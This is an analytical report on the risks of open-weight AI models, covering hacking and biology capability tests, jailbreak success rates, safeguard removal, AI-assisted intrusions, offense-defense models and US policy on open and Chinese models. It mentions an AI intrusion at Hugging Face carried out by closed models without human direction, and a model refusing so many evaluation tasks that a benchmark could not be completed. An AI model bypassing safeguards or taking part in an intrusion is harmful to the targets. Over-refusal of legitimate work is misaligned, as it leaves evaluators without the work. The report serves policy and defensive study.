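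OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, but released it anyway. The marginal risk was probably small on this test, because anyone could already download DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which did about as well. But if every developer reasons this way, a series of open models can add up to a large increase in what anyone can do, even if each release looks nearly harmless because the model is only slightly more capable than the last.

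A high score also does not show that a beginner could carry out the work. It is easier to test answers to questions about a failed experiment than to test whether someone can run an experiment, and a person who cannot tell good advice from bad may not benefit from a model that is usually right.

In 2026, SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, tested GLM-5.2's ability and willingness to help with offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

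CAISI's results for the same model were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that had a clearly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. Such tasks are also part of ordinary security work, which may be why the model did not refuse them. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI's biology test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it is evidence of weak safeguards but not of dangerous knowledge.

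Refusal rates apply only to a model as its developer published it, because people with the right skills can remove the safeguards on open weights. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text gives more lasting protection, because the model can then provide less dangerous information even if it no longer refuses. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering protects open-weight models more robustly than other methods. It seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

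Filtering pretraining data also has limits. The datasets are so large that developers cannot be sure they have removed every dangerous passage, and removing too much makes a model less useful. This is a bigger problem for hacking than for biology, because most customers can do without detailed knowledge of pathogens, but the programming skill they pay for is much the same skill an attacker needs. GLM-5.3 also gained most of its ability to build exploits after pretraining, when filtering could no longer prevent it. A developer might therefore publish a strong coding model with little knowledge of biological weapons, but would find it much harder to publish one that cannot hack.

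Filtering also happens only if the developer chooses to do it. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions about it.

The machine-learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still monitor or withdraw Opus 4.6. But if open models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, people can already download a model that raises the same doubt, and no one can withdraw it.

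### Documented misuse

The clearest documented harm from open weights is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which has little to do with frontier models. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. People have also fine-tuned many open models specifically for harmful tasks. These cases confirm that criminals use open models and that developers cannot stop them. They do not support the backfire argument, though, because the image generators were available long before the 2026 restrictions, and using them did not depend on losing access to Claude.

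Some of the best-known cases of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe cites two Anthropic reports on attackers who used Claude. One concerns "vibe hacking", in which criminals leave much of the technical work of an intrusion to an AI agent. The other describes what Anthropic called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Claude's safeguards failed to prevent either. Closed models also carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face, although no criminal was directing them.

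Safeguards on closed models vary widely. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a non-profit research group, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025 skilled attackers given ten tries could get around leading models' safeguards about half the time. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the technique, but never worked against Claude. Determined attackers can evidently still find other ways to misuse Claude, but with more effort.

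Developers of closed models can also withdraw a single capability from all users. On 8 December, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

More of the well-known cases involve closed models, but this may be because those attacks are easier to trace, not because attackers prefer closed models. Anthropic found the attackers who used Claude because it could see what they were doing. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, investigators may be unable to tell which model they used, or whether they used one at all. Suppose investigators identify the model in half of attacks that use a closed model, but in only a twentieth of those that use an open one. Ten known attacks with closed models and one with an open model would then suggest about 20 attacks of each kind.

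Open models became much better at hacking only in the second half of 2026, so attackers have had little time to use them and investigators have had even less time to report attacks. The shortage of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is small. It is also a reason to be careful with predictions of disaster, such as the warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with GLM-5.3's skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and Brockman was describing what he expected to happen, not attacks that had occurred.

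### What attackers need besides a model

Zhang lists six things that determine how dangerous an attacker is: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A capable model can replace some of the skill and knowledge and save a good deal of time, but it does little to help a gang collect a ransom without being caught.

Saxe describes hacking as an economy in which specialists sell each other what they need. Some break into networks and sell the access, others trade in cyber-weapons, and others move the money. AISI's simulated attacks begin with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first. This difference is less reassuring when criminals can buy that access from a broker.

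In Saxe's view, no single task holds back most of this economy, so a model that was good at only one task would change little. The danger comes from agents that can help with many tasks in a row. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If an attack has *n* independent stages with chances of success *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its overall chance is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*.

If an attack has four stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success, it succeeds about 6 percent of the time. A model that raises one stage to 70 percent brings this to about 9 percent, while one that raises all four to 70 percent brings it to 24 percent. If an attacker has almost no chance at one stage and the model cannot help with it, the overall chance stays close to zero however much the model helps with the others.

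To build a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill with living organisms. A language model can give advice about these but cannot supply them. An attack on a computer network happens almost entirely in software, which an AI agent can operate directly. Improvements in models are therefore likely to increase successful hacking sooner than successful biological attacks, although a single biological attack could do far more damage.

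Money is becoming less of an obstacle to hacking. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost about the same, each success on Doing Life cost nearer $140 (42 ÷ 0.3). That is still little for a criminal who hopes to collect a large ransom. Running a model privately costs more, since the original Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the most advanced chips. But GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3, so an attacker can run it on less hardware.

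Open models probably help moderately capable attackers most. A small criminal group with some experience and a way to get paid, but too few skilled people, could use an open model to attack many more targets. It also has good reason to avoid a closed service that might record its activity and ban it. A leading intelligence agency would probably gain less because it already has skilled hackers and its own tools, as would a complete beginner, who may not know which network to attack or what to do after breaking in.

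### What defenders gain

Defenders can download the same models. Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to search 269 software projects and found 2,436 vulnerabilities, including 1,097 of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The vulnerabilities were in operating systems, browsers and network software. Some were about 40 years old and had survived decades of human review, so defenders would probably not have found them soon without the model.

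Restricted access can also produce large gains. According to Fasano and colleagues, Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. But Anthropic chose the partners. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, not only a limited number of organisations that closed companies select, Baptista and Chen report. Volunteers maintain some of the software large companies rely on, and a flaw they miss can affect everyone who uses it.

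Open weights also let companies build specialised security tools. The Next Web describes two released in the same week: Cisco's Antares models, which look for vulnerabilities in code, and Mistral's Shieldstral, a classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that hosts an open model can use a classifier like Shieldstral to add some of the protection of a closed service. This protects against misuse by the company's customers, but not by people who run the model themselves.

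Supporters and critics disagree about whether attackers or defenders can use the new abilities faster. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Zhang adds that defenders have to guard against every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

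Defenders have the advantage that fixing a flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update from every attacker who would have used that flaw. The benefit depends on how quickly people install updates, so large technology companies will gain sooner than hospitals with old equipment. An update can also help attackers for a while, because it reveals where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write an exploit when given the patch. As open models get better at this, organisations that are slow to update will have less time before an attack.

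Ordinary security measures still help. AISI repeats the National Cyber Security Centre's advice that organisations should adopt basic protections and use AI to defend themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded only on ranges with no active defenders, and it failed against Zero Energy's stronger controls. GPT-6 Astra had already overcome those controls, so they may not stop the open models of 2027.

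## When withholding a model reduces harm

Open models took about five to seven months to match the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. AISI describes such a gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Withholding a model reduces harm if attackers have to wait while defenders repair their systems, but it can increase harm if attackers soon find another model and most defenders do not.

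### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open model as the harm it adds through deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models and older technologies already allow. A model that only repeats information about a dangerous virus that is already on Wikipedia adds no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

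To measure an open model's marginal risk, an analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, gives evidence of what the model adds, assesses how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The threats in those six may still be serious, but the studies do not show that open models made them worse. Most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

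Marginal risk varies a lot between threats. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. The first judgement assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Open models can now carry out whole network attacks in tests, so that assumption needs checking again.

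What a person gained from Kimi K3.1 Pro also depended on which model they had been using. Anyone could already download GLM-5.3, so its users gained only the difference in skill between the two models. People whom Claude's safeguards had stopped gained unmonitored access to hacking skills close to those of Mythos 5.

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not have done by other means. But estimating this marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to withhold a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed.

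### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether attackers or defenders gain more when researchers publish something both can use. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019. Critics of the delay drew an analogy to computer security, where publishing a software flaw often makes everyone safer.

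Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publication helps defenders if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge, a good defence exists, and they can put it in place widely.

Software flaws are usually easy to fix. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Other misuses of AI are harder to counter. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in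 computer security. Their conclusion does not account for the other benefits of open science.

A lab that plans to publish a risky model can always argue that a competitor will soon publish a similar one. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each lab can excuse its own release by pointing to the others.

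Their rule is useful for setting a standard that every developer should follow, but less useful for predicting the effect of restricting one company, because competitors' models will exist whether or not they should. A government that withdrew Fable 5 assuming nobody else would publish a similar model would have overestimated the harm it was preventing.

### How long each group waits

Commey uses a mathematical model to examine who would still get a similar capability if an AI model were withheld, and how soon, across three groups. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Defenders include small organisations and volunteer programmers, who often lack these routes. Opportunistic attackers mostly have no substitute and act only when a capable model is easy to get.

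When a lab withholds a model, each group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ (an average wait of 1/λ years), like the customers looking for resellers in the earlier example. Commey writes λ*S* for skilled adversaries and λ*D* for defenders. Access soon matters more than access later, so Commey discounts future time at a rate ρ. With ρ = 0.35, a year from now counts about 70 percent as much as today, and permanent access starting today is worth 1/0.35, or 2.86 discounted years. A group that has to find a substitute gets, on average,

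discounted access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A second formula gives what releasing the weights would add. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to a group that has it, release adds on average

added capability = *q* · e^(−λ*t*).

The table applies both formulas to Commey's baseline, whose values are illustrative and not estimated from data.

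| | Skilled adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, λ | 0.95 a year | 0.70 a year |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Discounted access under restriction | 2.088 years | 1.905 years |
| Usefulness of the model, *q* | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Capability that release adds at one year | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Under restriction, the adversaries get about 0.18 more discounted years of access than the defenders. At one year, release helps the defenders slightly more than the adversaries. The model is more useful to the adversaries, but more defenders still lack a substitute.

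The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With λ*S* = 0.2, λ*D* = 1.5 and *q* = 1 for both, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries at one year and only 0.22 to the defenders. By then most defenders have found a substitute and most adversaries have not, so restriction mainly holds back adversaries, as intended.

Neither result is enough to choose a policy. A unit of capability may let an attacker do more damage than it lets a defender prevent. Opportunistic attackers also gain nearly all of the model's value from its release, because their λ is close to zero.

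An adversary may also have a substitute from the start. The June order, for example, cited foreign military intelligence agencies. If such an agency already had an equally good model, the order would have deprived it of only a backup. Withholding the model would then be worthwhile only if preventing misuse by others and avoiding any lasting losses outweighed what defenders and ordinary users gave up.

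### The effect of a shared open substitute

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In 2026, however, the most visible substitutes were open-weight models, which become available to both groups on the same day. Commey acknowledges that this assumption rules out such shared events, but they make a large difference.

Suppose an equally good open model appears after six months and both groups can use it immediately, so neither waits longer than six months. With Commey's baseline rates, the adversaries' advantage in discounted access falls from 0.18 years to 0.02, or about eight days. Commey's baseline also has an average wait of more than a year, which is too long for any capability that open developers match in six months.

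A short lag also changes how what release adds for adversaries compares with what it adds for defenders. At the baseline rates, release adds more to adversaries for roughly the first seven months and more to defenders after that. At three months, for instance, it adds 0.87 to adversaries and 0.80 to defenders. If an open-weight model matches the withheld one after five to seven months, the restriction ends in practice before defenders start to lose more from it than adversaries do.

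This weakens the claim that restriction mainly delays defenders, at least for hacking. It also limits what restriction can achieve. Most of restriction's value has to come from stopping opportunistic attackers for a few months, or from what defenders accomplish in that time. But not everyone can use a new open model right away. Kimi K3 needs expensive hardware, so a well-funded attacker may get it running before a small hospital does.

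### Four release policies

Commey compares four things a lab could do with a finished model:

- **Controlled access:** the lab keeps the weights and decides who can use the model through its service.
- **Defenders first:** selected defenders get the model immediately, and everyone else gets the weights after a fixed period.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the lab publishes the weights immediately with default safeguards, which skilled users can remove.
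- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the lab publishes the weights immediately with few safeguards.

Commey scores each policy by its effect on society, counting benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, then subtracting the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The harm from attacks rises disproportionately as attackers get further ahead of defenders.

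At the baseline, the defenders-first option scores best at −1.07, just ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and minimally restricted weights score −1.96. The best head start for defenders is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

Safeguards can be worth having even though skilled users can remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13 percent, which is why safeguarded weights score so much better than minimally restricted ones.

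Commey then varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights performed best in 43.6 percent of them, the defenders-first policy in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. The table shows how often a policy performed best when each input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Policy | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
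|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' speed in finding substitutes | Controlled access | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse after release | Controlled access | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | Controlled access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses from controlled access | Controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Added protection when many defenders take part | Safeguarded open weights | 26.8% | 60.4% |
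| Extra lasting loss from minimal restrictions | Minimally restricted weights | 11.4% | 2.2% |

The case for controlled access depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how fast skilled adversaries find substitutes. A restriction that stops many less capable people may be worthwhile even if a foreign government or a capable gang will get the technology anyway, as supporters of the backfire argument often say.

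The risk of sudden withdrawal counts against controlled access, although Commey's baseline sets the one-time losses from withdrawal at zero. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the June order cut off businesses and governments in allied countries without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a country that relies on a foreign company's model can lose some of its protection overnight.

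Safeguarded open weights did best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, but this is not the probability that they are the best policy. Commey spread the combinations evenly across ranges chosen for illustration, and nobody knows whether a low level of misuse is as likely as a high one. Changing the ranges also changed the results. Controlled access did best in only 7.7 percent of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges. With wider ranges it did best in 32.3 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for safeguarded open weights. Defenders first did best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them its margin was less than 0.01, compared with a median margin of 0.227 across all combinations.

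### Giving defenders a head start

A lab can withhold a model from the public while letting defenders use it, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access and warns that market incentives alone will not get new defensive tools adopted in time.

Early access protects people only after defenders have found flaws, fixed them and installed the fixes. If they finish this at a rate of μ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the head start ends is

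μ / (μ + λ*S*) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ*S*)τ)).

In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders take an average of 0.4 years, or nearly five months. A six-month head start then works about 60 percent of the time. But if defenders take two years on average and adversaries find a substitute in three months, a full year's head start works only 11 percent of the time. A longer one barely helps, because the chance can never exceed one in nine.

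Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the main limit on defenders' progress. The roughly 50 partners now had to verify, disclose and fix the ones they had found, so the number of discoveries overstates the protection gained so far. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participating organisations. The head start could then protect more systems, but the new organisations had two months less to prepare than the original partners.

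*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models release timing in more detail. A lab first decides when to give its new model to a defender and when to give it to an adversary. The two then race, in weekly steps, to fix or exploit the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users take another nine weeks to install. The adversary only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, though it can also work out an exploit from a published fix.

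The adversary's shorter route gives it an advantage when both sides have the same AI. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an adversary with Mythos Preview has a 31 percent chance each week of finding a flaw and, once it has found one, a 26 percent chance each week of turning it into an exploit. The average time for each step is one divided by its weekly chance, so the adversary needs about 7 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). A defender with Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks to ship a fix. If the adversary has only the older Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12 weeks, and the defender usually finishes first.

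Giving both sides a better model therefore does little for the defender. When both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the modeled frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall result barely changed. Withholding the new model from both sides doesn't help the defender either, since they remain evenly matched with weaker models. The June order came close to doing this when it took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing's defenders as well as from everyone else.

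For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best policy is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. When they randomly varied the estimated skills of the AI models, giving defenders some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on which new model the lab was releasing.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of days. With one flaw at stake instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. The length also depends on what delay costs the lab, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results. Their agreement is weaker evidence than measurements of real security teams would be.

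Landolt and colleagues also assume that the adversary cannot get the new capability until the lab publishes it. Commey's model includes the possibility that the adversary gets it earlier. This possibility mattered in 2026, when open models matched Mythos Preview after about 150 to 210 days. A 168-day head start would have ended at about the time the capability stopped being exclusive, and a longer one would have done little except keep the closed model from legitimate users. An adversary who stole the weights or got a similar model sooner would have shortened the useful period further.

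### If restriction speeds up substitutes

The backfire argument depends on restrictions making substitutes arrive sooner. Commey's comparison of policies leaves this effect out, because each group's rate of finding a substitute stays the same however severe the restriction is.

Commey does have an equation for how hard each group tries. A group's rate is a fixed part plus *ke*, where *e* is its effort and *k* is how much each unit of effort helps. If *v* is the value of access and *c* sets the cost of effort, the group tries until

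*ce* = *vk* / (λ + ρ)².

In Commey's equation, people search harder for substitutes when access is worth more or searching is easier, but no term represents how strict the restriction is. Commey leaves the link between strictness and search effort to future research. The equation also describes only the search for substitutes, whereas displacement happens partly because open developers make better substitutes after they gain customers and money.

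Evidence from other technologies suggests that restrictions can increase efforts to develop alternatives. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that limited exports to China of goods with military uses. It compares firms that used the restricted goods with firms that used goods the rule had narrowly spared. Research spending rose by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent at the affected firms. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications for related products. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a similar reaction to recent chip controls, which limited China's access in the short term but made its push for self-sufficiency more urgent.

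These findings do not transfer directly to AI models. The 2007 rule was long-lasting, while the June order ended after 18 days, and higher research spending does not make a competing product arrive proportionally sooner. Restrictions can also reduce innovation. Chinese firms that the US sanctioned directly have produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they lost American collaborators. Open developers who learn from Claude's answers could suffer a similar loss when Anthropic withdraws a model.

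Still, the 49.1 percent figure can help illustrate how Commey's results would change. If half of each group's rate comes from effort, and a restriction raises that half by 49.1 percent, the adversaries' average wait falls from 12.6 months to 10.1. At one year, release would then add 0.34 to the adversaries instead of 0.43, and 0.40 to the defenders instead of 0.47. Restriction would delay the adversaries less, which weakens the case for it, but it would also delay the defenders less.

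The change matters more for opportunistic attackers. Under controlled access, Commey keeps their misuse at 4 percent of its level after an unrestricted release, and it stays there forever. In reality it would rise once a good open model appeared. Suppose one arrives at a rate of *x* per year and allows as much misuse as releasing the original model would have. Withholding the original then prevents only

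ρ / (ρ + *x*)

of the opportunistic misuse that it prevents in Commey's model. If an open match takes six months on average, *x* is 2 and the share is 15 percent. If the restriction itself speeds this up to five months, *x* is 2.4 and the share falls to 13 percent. Most of the loss comes from the ordinary progress of open models, and displacement adds comparatively little.

Even if withholding a model makes substitutes arrive faster, it cannot give opportunistic attackers access sooner than immediate publication, which gives them the model on the first day. But supporters of the backfire argument usually propose a different alternative to withholding, which is to keep selling the closed model with its safeguards.

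A simple calculation covers that case. Let *g* be the misuse that gets past the closed model's safeguards, as a share of the misuse that an equally good open model would allow. A government withdraws the closed model for *W* days, and the withdrawal brings the open match forward by *m* days. If the closed model returns before the match arrives, the withdrawal prevents *gW* days' worth of misuse and adds (1 − *g*)*m*. It causes more misuse than it prevents if

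(1 − *g*)*m* > *gW*.

When a model's safeguards let through a tenth of the misuse, withdrawing the model for 18 days backfires if a matching open-weight model arrives more than two days sooner as a result. If the safeguards let through half, the open-weight model would have to arrive more than 18 days sooner. A government's withdrawal of a model is therefore most likely to backfire when the safeguards already work well, because it then prevents little misuse.

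There is no evidence that the June order brought any open model forward, even by two days. GLM-5.2 was finished before the order. The calculation counts only one generation of models. If new customers and money also bring later open models forward, the added harm grows with each one. If open developers lose valuable training data, *m* could be negative. Any harm to defenders who lost the closed model is additional.

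Restrictions can also push people who have no supervised alternative to use AI where no one can monitor them, as Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes thinks more of them would use monitored services if access were subsidised. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using banned public AI tools. This is good evidence that people get round bans, but most of those employees were presumably doing ordinary work, and the survey does not show that they switched to open weights.

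### What nobody has measured

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Commey lists six quantities that someone would have to measure to use the model for a real decision:

1. how long skilled adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long different kinds of defenders take, and what it costs them to do so legally;
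3. how long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is actually in use;
4. how many attackers act only because a model is freely available, and how much harm they do;
5. how much extra protection comes from having many defenders take part, and whether a given capability is cheaper to use for attack or for defence;
6. how often safeguards block legitimate security work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

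The time open models take to match closed ones in tests is not a substitute for the first two. An adversary may steal a closed model long before an open model matches it, and a defender may be unable to run the open model when it does. The Hugging Face intrusion is one example of the sixth, but it doesn't establish a rate.

The backfire argument also depends on a seventh quantity, how many days earlier the next open models appear because of a restriction. This is probably the hardest to measure, because researchers would have to estimate when those models would have appeared without the restriction. Companies' internal release plans from before and after the June order would help, but the companies have not published them.

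The third quantity should be the easiest to measure. Glasswing's partners know when they got access to Mythos Preview, and they could record when they shipped each fix and how many users had installed it. In July 2026 the US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-discovered vulnerabilities and passes them to the organisations that can fix them. According to Commey, Gold Eagle's launch announcement gave no figures on how quickly those organisations were fixing vulnerabilities.

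## Rules for closed models and rules for open ones

Governments have had to act without these measurements. In 2026 the US government concentrated on closed models, because officials can ask an American company to delay releasing one, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The European Union regulates both kinds but gives most open models lighter obligations.

### How one-sided rules move users

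A rule that binds only closed developers can make their models arrive later, cost more or refuse more requests, and each of these gives some users a reason to switch to open models. Delay is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose open developers would match a closed model four months after its planned release, and a government review delays that release by 30 days. If the open developers work independently of the closed model, it is on the market ahead of them for three months instead of four. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at its release, and with a lag of that length the same review would remove nearly half of the closed model's lead.

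The actual effect is probably smaller, because a review can run alongside the tests a lab does anyway, and open developers who learn from closed models' answers also have to wait for the release. But customers may also switch because they expect further delays. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relays a CNBC report that makes a similar argument about competition and the White House's June measures.

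Rules that apply only to closed models also affect developers, since they give an undecided company one more reason to publish its weights. This matters most for companies like Meta that earn their money elsewhere and give up little by releasing a model. Open models can then become stronger even if no users leave closed ones.

### US testing and the exemption for open weights

President Trump's executive order of 2 June lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August the White House showed the leading AI companies a framework for testing those models. Under the framework, developers are asked to submit closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art hacking ability. American open-weight models are exempt, and the framework does not cover Chinese models.

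The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so public knowledge of it comes from people who described it to reporters. Officials have not publicly explained the exemption. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the administration wanted to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that the US loses the AI race to China. They also note that open models were not yet as capable as the best American closed ones, which would make them a lower priority for testers.

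That second reason weakened quickly. Ten days after the White House meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored within three points of Mythos Preview at building exploits. The framework could not have covered a Chinese model, but it also exempts American ones such as Amazon's Ergo, which in December scored about as high as Fable 5 on a general index. Unless the White House has changed the rule, Amazon could publish Ergo's weights without offering the government a test, while Anthropic would be expected to submit a closed model of similar ability. Ergo may be worse at hacking than its general score suggests, but the government would have to test it to find out.

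The main objection to the exemption is that a model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, and open weights put fewer limits on who can use it. Dario Amodei had already called in July for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The opposite objection is that even voluntary testing pressures closed developers. 新华网 reports that some industry representatives think it would be risky to release a model without the review. It also cites the Wall Street Journal's point that companies and the White House may disagree about which abilities count as state of the art.

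Open models may lose the exemption. People familiar with the framework said the government might review them later if their abilities improved substantially. A test at that point could still inform defenders, but it could affect the release only if it took place before the weights were published.

Other parts of US policy were just as unsettled. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest closed models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Hess (2026) reports in *US still pinning down AI approach* that a draft executive order to create a public-private body to supervise releases had stalled by late August. That month the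 White House also published a 24-page technology strategy that does not mention open weights, although Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that a separate AI plan is still due.

### The proposals against Chinese models

Kimi K3's launch in July revived a debate about whether Americans should be able to use Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, describes officials looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, such as limiting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings. By late August, according to Hess, the White House was also considering a ban.

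Supporters of action fear that China is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on it. Nvidia and other technology companies opposed a ban, and Microsoft's July letter had already gathered signatures against restricting open models. Some opposition came from people close to the administration. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, suggested that the labs' own defences against distillation made government intervention less urgent. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, quotes Chinese experts who predicted that a ban would expose American weaknesses without stopping Chinese progress. Their view is unsurprising in the Global Times, a state newspaper, but American opponents also worried about losing cheap and capable models.

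By late November the US had not restricted any Chinese developer over its models. The table shows the measures that officials and members of Congress had proposed.

| Measure | Latest reported status | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List for model developers | Considered; not used by mid-October | Companies that export to the developers |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened by the Treasury secretary in July | Anyone who does business with the developers |
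| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion on 20 November | American companies that use them |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October | Federal agencies and their software suppliers |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed; not law by mid-October | The Defense Department and its suppliers |

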